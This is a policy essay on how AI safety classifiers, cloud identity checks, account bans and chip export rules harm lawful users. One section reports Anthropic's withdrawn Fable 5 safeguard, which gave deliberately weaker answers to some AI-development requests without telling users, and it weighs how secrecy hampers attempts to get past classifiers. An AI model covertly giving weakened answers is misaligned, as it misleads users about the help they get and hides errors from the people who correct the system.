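Flagged requests to OpenAI's programming tool Codex go to GPT-5.2, a weaker model, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog. After repeated flags, OpenAI reroutes all requests from that account until the user verifies their identity or the restriction expires. The post cites dozens of reports of false alarms on Codex's GitHub page, but these aren't enough to tell how common false alarms were.

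At first the switch could be hard to notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a forum thread from February, a paying customer said the tool had suddenly become slower and felt different. The customer's logs showed that GPT-5.2 had answered but not why, and the cause could have been a technical fault. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's plan to add notices to its coding tools. By the end of April, the blog post described a notice inside the product.

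On OpenAI's API, one person's requests can also cut off colleagues. Under the rules for its newer cyber models, set out in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspicious activity can temporarily cut off an entire organisation if it does not attach a separate identifier to each user. If the organisation does attach identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. A security company with 500 analysts behind one unlabelled account could therefore lose access because of one analyst's legitimate test. Blocking a shared IP address has a similar effect, but here the customer can prevent it by labelling its users.

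OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that extra checks can delay an answer as well as withhold it. Users who think OpenAI has made a mistake can give a thumbs-down or contact support. OpenAI also suggests narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary technical detail, but a scientist may need that detail to get a useful answer.

### Hidden safeguards

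Users could not see one of Fable 5's original safeguards, so they could not complain about it. According to the model's 319-page safety document, Fable 5 would give weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, without telling users that Anthropic was limiting its help (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

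Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available AI models, called the loss of access "appalling" because it happened in secret. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for everyone else. Some critics compete with Anthropic or have long opposed its closed approach, but Goldman notes that AI safety experts who usually side with the company also objected.

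A hidden safeguard can do more damage per mistake than a visible one. Suppose an engineer asks how to train a model to detect tumours, and a classifier mistakes the question for advanced AI development. An open refusal would send the engineer to another model or a textbook, but a deliberately weak answer might lead them to spend a week on a poor method or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. The engineer would also have no reason to report the error, so the provider would lose one of its main ways of finding false positives. It then couldn't treat a low rate of complaints as evidence that the classifier is precise.

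Secrecy does make a safeguard harder to get past. Someone testing a visible classifier can see when an attempt fails and adjust the next one, while a hidden safeguard gives them much less feedback. In principle, the provider could then block a narrower set of requests, because it would need less margin against repeated attempts. In the safety document, Anthropic argued instead that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. That explains why it wanted a technical limit, but a visible one could serve the same purpose.

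Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to make the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By the autumn, Anthropic's list of tasks that trigger a visible switch to another model included a narrow set of AI-development tasks, such as designing AI chips or systems for training a model across many machines.

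Whether people notice a switch to another model still depends on how they use Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered. A company that runs Fable 5 in an unattended automated process could easily miss the switch too.

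## How many lawful customers would identity checks turn away?

A know-your-customer (KYC) check screens customers, usually before their first request, so someone who fails it can lose access to the whole service, whereas a safety classifier screens one request at a time. In 2024 the US government proposed KYC checks for foreign customers of American cloud providers. Its figures imply that the checks would have covered between 2,000 and 1.8 million new accounts a year, but it did not estimate how many lawful customers would fail.

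### The 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was a draft rule based on two presidential orders. The first, from January 2021, was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can find out who they are. The second, from October 2023, addressed the training of large AI models.

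The draft covered American companies that offer processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own software, including as a free trial. The agency interpreted this broadly enough to include content delivery networks. American resellers would have had the same duties, and providers could have kept foreign resellers only if those resellers ran equivalent checks.

Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of each visit to the account. They would have verified the identity of every foreign customer. If the customer was a company, they would also have verified any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. They would have kept the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

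The draft counted citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone located in the United States as US persons. A French student in Boston would therefore not have needed verification, although the same student counted as foreign under the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5.

Each provider would have set its own rules for customers it could not verify. It could refuse the account, allow limited use while it kept trying to verify the customer, or close the account later. It also needed some form of redress for legitimate customers who failed the checks, but the draft set no deadline for providing it. Refusing a lawful customer was not an offence, but a violation could cost a provider $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful one could bring up to 20 years in prison.

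### Training reports and the power to cut off countries

A provider would also have had 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity, the expected amount of computation, the training dates, the type of chip, how the customer protected the finished model, and any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed it. The agency left the technical definition of such a model for later.

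These reports would have exposed lawful customers' plans to a foreign government, though they would not have turned anyone away. In a joint letter, CCIA (2024) and other technology trade groups pointed out that the reports required information about customers' training and security practices that providers do not readily have. They suggested limiting the reports to countries of concern. Since the duty applied whenever a provider had "reason to believe" that such training might happen, a cautious provider would probably have reported some customers who were doing something else.

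The draft's "special measures" had the largest potential for collateral harm. They would have let the Commerce Secretary bar a foreign person, or everyone in a foreign country, from American cloud services. To bar a whole country, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a "significant number" of people there used or resold these services for cyberattacks. This test depends on the number of attackers, regardless of how many lawful customers the country has. A country with 1,000 attackers among 10 million accounts could therefore meet it more easily than one with 100 attackers among 10,000 accounts, even though attackers are a hundred times more common in the second.

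The draft contained some restraints. The Secretary would have had to consider the effect on legitimate business and consult other departments, and a measure would have lapsed after a year unless renewed. The rule's text gave providers 180 days to comply, though the agency's explanatory notes mention 30.

The proposal seems never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a March 2025 copy of the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The November 2026 remote-access rule, which makes data centres ask where some customers' parent companies are based, is a separate export control.

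### The government's estimate

The agency's impact tables in the Federal Register (2024) give a low and a high figure for nearly everything. The third row below is calculated from the first two.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Providers running checks | 20 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per provider per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| New accounts to check, in total per year | 2,000 | 1,837,000 |
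| Staff cost per account | $39 | $39 |
| Total cost per year | $270,672 | $171.7 million |

The range is wide because the agency did not know how many companies resell cloud services. For the high estimate, it counted all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the cost analysis flawed.

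The account numbers also look doubtful. Even the high figure works out to fewer than three new foreign customers a day per provider, which seems far too low for the few companies that dominate the market. The estimate also leaves out existing customers, although the draft covered them. The number of people checked in the first year could therefore have been above 1.8 million, even if far fewer than 1,837 companies were involved.

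The estimate counts only the providers' own costs, such as staff time and legal review, and leaves out the costs to customers who wait, give up or fail the check. Even so, the providers' costs show why a small reseller might stop serving foreigners. On the low figures, updating the identity programme and certifying it to the government would cost about $6,600 a year, however many customers the reseller had. Spread over 100 new foreign accounts, that is $66 each, which is more than the check itself costs, and over ten accounts it is $660 each. Some banks have dropped whole groups of clients for similar reasons. The draft would have eased the burden on resellers by letting them adopt their supplier's programme.

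### What critics said

The most awkward objection for the government was that Americans would have to prove their identity too. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that a provider can't verify only foreigners, because a foreigner could avoid the check by claiming to be American. The draft partly reflected this, since it required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. If half of new customers are American, checking everyone would double the number of people who could fail.

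ITIF also expected delays. Few countries have widely available electronic identification, so ITIF thought staff would have to check identity papers and business registrations by hand, remotely and in many languages. The agency assumed this would take 20 minutes per customer.

Serious attackers might still pass the checks. ITIF listed stolen payment cards, shell companies and verified accounts bought on the black market as ways around them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that cloud companies made a similar argument about fake identities. If ITIF and the companies are right, a large share of those who fail will be lawful customers with poor paperwork. The government could answer that the checks were also meant to leave records for investigators, and that even a false identity can be a lead. That benefit doesn't depend on turning the attacker away, so it might be a stronger reason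 to collect records than to refuse customers.

The privacy objection applies even to customers who pass the checks. The Global Network Initiative warned in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that large stores of customer data would attract hackers and government demands. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, thought the rule would undermine American efforts on privacy and international data transfers. The draft rule required providers to restrict access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption. These safeguards would help against hackers but not against a lawful order to hand over the records.

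Critics also predicted that law-abiding foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Companies had made the same prediction about the government's power to cut off countries when it first asked for comments in 2021. A count of refusals would miss these customers. For example, a Danish company might switch to a German provider to avoid sending in its director's passport, and so lose the service it preferred without ever being refused.

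Most of these critics represented companies that would have paid for the checks or wanted to keep foreign customers. Industry opinion was also more varied than the later comments suggest. The agency reported that those who responded in 2021 generally supported verifying the identity of all prospective customers, though some thought skilled attackers would get past the checks.

Several groups preferred an alternative already in the draft, which would have exempted a provider from the identity checks, though not the training reports, if it ran an approved programme to detect and stop abuse. The provider would look for warning signs, such as unusual activity on an account, and respond by monitoring or suspending the account. CCIA wanted the government to emphasise this option more, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s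 Proposed Regulation* describes the institute's work on how companies could run such programmes together.

This would spare customers who lack identity documents but behave normally. It would also bring back the errors of automated monitoring, since a lawful security test can look like an attack. ITIF complained that the exemption was too uncertain to rely on, and the draft did allow the government to revoke it at any time.

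### How a lawful customer fails

In a remote identity check, the customer usually submits a photograph of an official document. Software or a member of staff assesses whether the document is genuine, and may also compare the picture on it with a photograph of the customer's face. A lawful customer can fail because the camera is poor, the software does not recognise an old identity card, or the name on the card no longer matches the one on the bank account. These problems are likely to be more common among people from countries whose documents the provider rarely sees.

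The draft did not require a national identity number, because the agency considered that too burdensome, and it let providers verify customers without documents. But the only alternative it listed for people without a street address was a box number at a US military post office, which very few foreign customers would have.

A company could fail an identity check because of a single owner. Suppose four siblings each own a quarter of a Kenyan software business, and one of them has no passport. Each sibling meets the 25% ownership test, so the provider would have to verify all four, and the missing passport could hold up the company's account.

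Checking names against government lists can also flag lawful customers whose names resemble a listed one. The agency expected providers to compare customers with lists of known malicious actors. Many people share a name, and a name written in Arabic or Chinese can have several spellings in English, so screening software often looks for near matches. Companies that screen against sanctions lists have the same problem. Suppose 10 of a provider's 1,000,000 customers are really on a list, and 0.5% of the others have a similar name. The software would flag about 5,000 lawful customers along with the 10. Like other checks, this one is imprecise because so few customers are the people it is meant to find.

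A date of birth would clear many of those 5,000. The draft did not require one, though providers could have asked for it anyway. The harm from a false match depends on how it is handled. A member of staff might clear it in minutes, or the customer might wait weeks without learning the reason.

The draft would have produced some of the missing evidence. Each year, providers would have told the government how often they failed to verify a foreign customer and how often they refused an account. These figures would have counted impostors and honest people together and left out anyone who abandoned the process.

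### Checking only the largest users

How many customers fail identity checks depends heavily on how many a provider checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose checking only customers above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to exempt developers who are not building the most advanced models. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Heim and colleagues take a similar view in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

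Identity checks might involve few customers if they applied only to training runs of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in the 2023 presidential order. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, so a customer would have to rent roughly 32,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be around $140 million. Probably only dozens of cloud customers can spend that much on one run.

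The table below compares the designs, using 50 customers for the threshold. The 1% and 10% failure rates are illustrative, and the calculation treats everyone checked as lawful, which should be nearly true.

| Who is checked | New customers checked per year | Lawful customers who fail at 1% | Lawful customers who fail at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers, low estimate | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |
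| Foreign customers, high estimate | 1,837,000 | 18,370 | 183,700 |
| All customers, if half are American | 3,674,000 | 36,740 | 367,400 |
| Only the largest users of computing power | 50 | 0 or 1 | 5 |

Narrowing who is checked reduces the harm far more than improving the check. Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% reduces the harm tenfold, while checking only the largest users instead of all foreign customers reduces it by a factor of 40 on the low estimate and almost 37,000 on the high one. The largest users can also recover from a mistake more easily, since a company spending $140 million can call someone at the provider.

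But the two designs have different targets. A hacker who wants to attack from an American address may need only one cheap server, so a threshold for AI training would miss the people the 2021 order was aimed at. The threshold would also have to be revised regularly, because cheaper chips bring more customers over a fixed threshold each year. Egan and Heim call for a "dynamic" threshold partly for this reason. ITIF objected that any threshold would be arbitrary and that malicious users could stay just below it.

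Barring a whole country would outweigh all these differences. If the government barred customers from a country with 200,000 lawful accounts, it would turn away more people than identity checks would if 10% of all foreign customers in the high estimate failed them.

### Identity checks as a way back in

AI providers already ask some users to prove who they are. When OpenAI repeatedly flags a programmer's requests as a cybersecurity risk, it moves the programmer to a weaker model until they verify their identity or the restriction expires. Anthropic asks some Claude users for identity documents, and access from an unsupported region can prompt the request.

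An identity check can reduce collateral harm when it gives customers who have already been restricted a way to appeal. Suppose a classifier wrongly restricts 1% of lawful programmers, and 95% of those can prove their identity. Only 0.05% of lawful programmers then remain restricted, compared with 1% if they had no way to appeal. If the provider instead demanded documents from everyone at the start, the same 5% failure rate would exclude 5% of lawful programmers.

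Restoring access after an identity check still leaves the burden on users whom the classifier misjudged. A programmer who works under a pseudonym, or who does not want to send a passport to an AI company, may prefer the weaker model. An identity check also does not show that a user has good intentions, so a provider that restores access this way is relying partly on the user's fear of being traced.

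### Banned accounts and appeals

Providers can also ban customers they have already admitted. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses. The figures below come from three Anthropic reports: *Platform Security* (2025), a later report and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
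|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, a period the table omits.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because they don't separate bans by reason. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated breaches of the usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and opening an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. The totals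 could include both fraudsters with thousands of automated accounts and travellers whose location Anthropic misread.

The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans, but they may undercount mistakes because more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to contest each ban. Innocent users may not appeal either, because some will open another account or switch to a competitor, and Anthropic's appeal form is available only to users who can log in to the banned account.

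Reviewers also make mistakes. They may uphold a wrongful ban because they see the same misleading evidence as the system that imposed it, or restore a guilty user who gives a convincing false explanation. If we assume no guilty users are restored, the number of wrongful bans is the number of reversals divided by the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and win. If 60% of them appeal and reviewers side with 70% of those, 42% get their accounts back, so 42,000 reversals would mean 100,000 wrongful bans. If only 10% appeal and reviewers still side with 70% of those, the same number of reversals would mean 600,000 wrongful bans.

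Calculating the false positive rate requires the number of lawful accounts as well as a correct count of wrongful bans. If there were 100 million lawful accounts, 100,000 wrongful bans would be a rate of 0.1%. Anthropic could estimate the number of wrongful bans much better by having reviewers who don't know the original decision examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed.

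## What do chip export controls do to lawful buyers?

Export controls on chips, like most identity checks, take effect before a sale, but a government agency makes the decision instead of the seller. A buyer who needs a licence has to wait while officials review the order. Most buyers eventually get their goods, so the collateral harm is mostly delay, cost and uncertainty.

### How a licence requirement works

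The exporter applies for the licence, but the buyer has to supply much of the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security has nine days for initial processing, which includes asking for anything missing. It then normally consults other departments, such as Defense and Energy, and committees settle any disagreements. The bureau must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though some steps, such as notifying Congress of certain exports, do not count towards the limit.

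In fiscal 2023 the agency processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It denied 2%, according to the freight website JCtrans, and returned most of the rest without a decision. Even the successful applicants had to wait for their licences. These figures cover every kind of controlled product, and applications to export AI chips to China would probably have fared much worse.

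A low refusal rate can also mean that companies expecting a refusal do not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from a "presumption of denial", under which the agency normally refuses a license, to case-by-case review. The agency predicted that this would bring 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

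### How long buyers wait

Waiting times have grown since 2023, but estimates vary widely:

| What the figure covers | Period | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | Fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| All applications | 2025 | 62 days on average |
| Chips for allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK | First half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| Technology exporters in a survey | 2026 | Average above 180 days for 56% of respondents |

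The 62-day average comes from a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in which Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cites the agency's own reports. The 76-day figure comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members want faster licences. The survey is *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank. A third of its respondents reported average waits of more than 300 days, but that is only about ten companies, because the survey had 31 substantive responses. Exporters with long delays also had more reason to reply.

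The official average may understate the wait because it normally counts only applications the agency has finished with. If officials decide 90 applications in 60 days each and leave another 10 undecided for a year, the average is still 60 days. Warren cites reports that the agency was holding some routine applications indefinitely.

BIS had already put license applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). JCtrans reported that an American official later that year called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The agency processed 30,500 applications in 2025, almost 20% fewer than in 2023. Fewer applications or slower processing could explain the fall. Warren asked the agency how many applications it had received, which would help show the size of the backlog. Her letter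 gives no approval rate for 2025.

Britain publishes the share of licence applications it completes within a set time, which is more useful than an average for anyone planning a purchase. In the first quarter of 2026, it completed 78% of standard individual licence applications within 60 working days in one of its two processing systems and 92% in the other, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). The British and American caseloads differ too much for a direct comparison.

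The cost of a delay depends on whether the buyer is otherwise ready to use the chips. Suppose a Thai company plans to rent out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each. If its building is finished and its customers are waiting, a 62-day delay costs it almost $3 million in revenue. If the building is still under construction, the same delay may cost it nothing. An unpredictable delay is harder to manage than a predictable one because the company can't tell customers when service will start or a bank when repayments will begin.

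Exporters also lose sales. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) argues that licensing delays let Chinese and other foreign companies supply the goods instead. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought the agency largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. The council represents companies that trade with China, but a Democrat and a Republican in the House have also taken up the complaint. Their bill would direct the agency to decide within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa introduce bipartisan bill to address historic backlog*.

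### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added two licence requirements to this system. One covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent a lot of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The other covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

For data centres, the limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs just under 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a month. A data centre with chips twice as powerful would reach the limit at about 380.

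A limit of 760 H100s allows far less computing power than the most advanced models need. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a training run in the 2023 presidential order. A low limit makes it harder to split a big job among several data centres, but it also covers Chinese companies doing much more modest work, such as a medical-imaging firm that rents 1,000 H100s. The agency exempted one common commercial use, the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, because it does not consider them the same threat.

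Law firms' summaries leave some doubt about whose use counts towards the limit. Morrison Foerster describe it as applying to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), refers to "an entity". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups is over the limit if their use is counted together, but far below it if each start-up is counted separately. Use in "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system, is counted together. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting to the agency on both the limit and how use is added up. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

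Customers with no connection to China can be affected too, because the requirement covers chips for use in the data centre, no matter who will use them. Suppose a Japanese data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and orders another 5,000 for Japanese universities. On a plain reading, it needs a licence for the new order too, and the universities have to wait. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. That might protect the universities, but a small operator may not be able to afford a second site.

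Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, a 90-day window, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator that applied on 1 December would get an answer around 1 February if its case took the 2025 average of 62 days, or at the end of May if it took 180 days.

### Who needs a licence because of their country?

The data centre limit of 12,000,000 TPP does not apply to the licence requirement for the five countries, so even a small buyer there can need a licence. Eight H100s, enough to fill one server, have a combined TPP of about 126,000, or roughly 1% of that limit.

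| Buyer | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian university buying 8 H100s | Yes | Destination |
| German company building a data centre in Singapore | Yes | Destination |
| American cloud company building in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, if it meets the reporting conditions | US headquarters |
| Japanese data centre renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No | TPP of 7.9 million, below the limit |
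| Japanese data centre renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes | TPP of 15.8 million, above the limit |
| Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary buying 8 H100s | Yes | Ownership |

The ownership requirement in the last row dates from November 2023. Its status became unclear after the government stopped enforcing another chip rule in May 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), the agency issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the meantime. The guidance let data centres keep using the chips they already had.

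Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from the destination requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The Malaysian university could therefore rent the same chips from Amazon or Microsoft without waiting for a licence, which limits the harm to its research, but the local data centre would lose its business. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators.

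The exclusion has a security rationale, since the US government can investigate and punish American companies more easily than foreign ones. But the location of a company's headquarters is another proxy, and being based in the United States does not guarantee compliance. Garekar reports that Super Micro, a US server supplier, is part of a Singaporean investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases and is also under scrutiny in the United States.

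### The evidence of diversion

The main case behind the rule is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the company's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China.

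Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 during an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there but does not show where they went. Malaysia's trade ministry has started checking whether companies re-exported chips from its territory and, if so, whether that was legal.

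Renting restricted chips to Chinese companies from Malaysia, unlike shipping them to China, was generally legal until the new rule. But Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. A data centre that followed the agency's published opinions could face an investigation over business it believed was lawful.

The case supports closer checks on large orders in South-East Asia, but it does not explain why Brazil is on the list. It also doesn't show how many buyers in the five countries divert chips. If 10 of 500 did, 98% of the buyers who needed a licence would be lawful. The share of chips that went to lawful buyers could be much lower, because one company like Megaspeed can order more chips than hundreds of universities combined.

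The government could instead have named the companies it suspects. Its Entity List identifies foreign companies that need a licence, so a new entry mainly affects one company and its trading partners. Warren says that, as of late July 2026, the agency had added no one since October 2025, and cites reports that it had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. The government's best answer is that a listed company can set up a new one under another name, while a destination requirement lets officials examine an order before the chips leave. Warren herself notes that companies often use shell companies this way. But shell companies are a weaker reason to require a licence from a well-known public university.

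### What governments and companies said

Governments in the region responded cautiously. Singapore said it was exploring how to secure "trusted access" for its companies, and Indonesia asked its data centre industry about the likely effects. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the country did not want to be a transit point for chips going to China and would scrutinise companies more closely. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave governments another reason to do so by warning that it might impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Such measures would harm lawful buyers in those countries because their governments had failed to stop evasion.

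Data centre companies mainly fear losing customers. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg the restrictions would reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and new data centres. He expected Malaysia to be hit particularly hard. Garekar suggests that the crackdown could end the region's data centre boom.

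Not all of that loss would be collateral harm. If a Malaysian data centre loses a Chinese AI company as a tenant, the rule has done what the government intended. But the owner may have borrowed to build for that tenant when serving it was legal, and local customers could lose their provider if the business fails. How much of this happens depends on how many licences the agency grants, since it reviews data centre applications case by case. The day after the announcement, the head of Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business pointed out that the rule was still interim.

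The rule also adds work for an agency that was already slow. Warren reports that the agency's parent, the Commerce Department, has lost about 20% of its staff. Powers (2026) observes in *Mind the Gap* that the agency is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. A small company unsure whether it needs a licence therefore gets less help and faces a greater risk if it guesses wrong.

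### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule is narrower than one the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended licensing for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers, and buyers in the top two would have needed no licence or could generally have expected approval, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026).

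The rule also offered trusted data centre operators a way to avoid applying for each shipment. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries could seek approval to build in many countries. Others, except those from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, could seek approval for a particular country, subject to limits on computing power, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion* (2025). The rule also exempted small orders, up to the equivalent of roughly 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer.

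The broader design might therefore have been easier on some lawful buyers. A Malaysian university ordering eight H100s could have used the small-order exemption, but a Polish or Indian company planning a very large data centre would have faced limits that the November rule does not impose. Nobody can measure the broader rule's effects, because the government never enforced it. After protests from industry and allied governments, the government announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Companies spent those 18 months unsure which parts still applied.

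### The affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025 the agency extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that the list does not name. Under this affiliates rule, a company automatically faces the same restrictions if listed companies own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Their stakes are added together, so two listed companies with 25% each are enough. The rule would also cover a 50–50 joint venture between a listed Chinese company and a German carmaker, even if the carmaker ran it.

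The agency suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 and estimated that a year's suspension would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That is less than 1% of the applications it processed in 2025, but applications are a small part of the work the rule creates. An exporter with 10,000 foreign customers might have to investigate the owners of all of them to find the three that need a licence. If it cannot trace an owner, it may decide the sale is not worth the risk.

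The restrictions were due to return on 10 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. The agency filed the extension on the afternoon of 5 November. Careful exporters had probably done much of the ownership research by then, and they may have to update it two months later. Warren criticised the suspension, arguing that the rule would have stopped listed companies from evading controls through firms they partly own.

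### Selling to China with conditions

In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters can now get a case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if they meet a list of conditions.

Some conditions for exporting chips have nothing to do with the buyer's conduct. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. A hospital in Chengdu could lose its order because American demand for that chip was low. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

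The buyer must also run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The application must list any remote users who are located in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate owners are there. A Chinese cloud provider could therefore have to give the US government the names of most of its customers. A start-up that signed up later would not be on the list, and the provider might have to turn it away or seek permission to serve it.

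The agency estimated that the change would lead to 100 extra applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate can hardly cover compiling a customer list, let alone the cost of laboratory tests.

The easier review applies only to users in China and Macau, so Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese carmaker therefore has a better chance of getting an H200 for its factory in Shanghai than for its design office in Munich, even though German officials could inspect the office and American officials would struggle to inspect the factory.

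### Checking where a chip is

A licence requirement based on destination relies on a prediction of where a chip will end up. Several proposals would require checks of the chip's location after delivery. In 2025, for example, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require these checks for exported AI chips.

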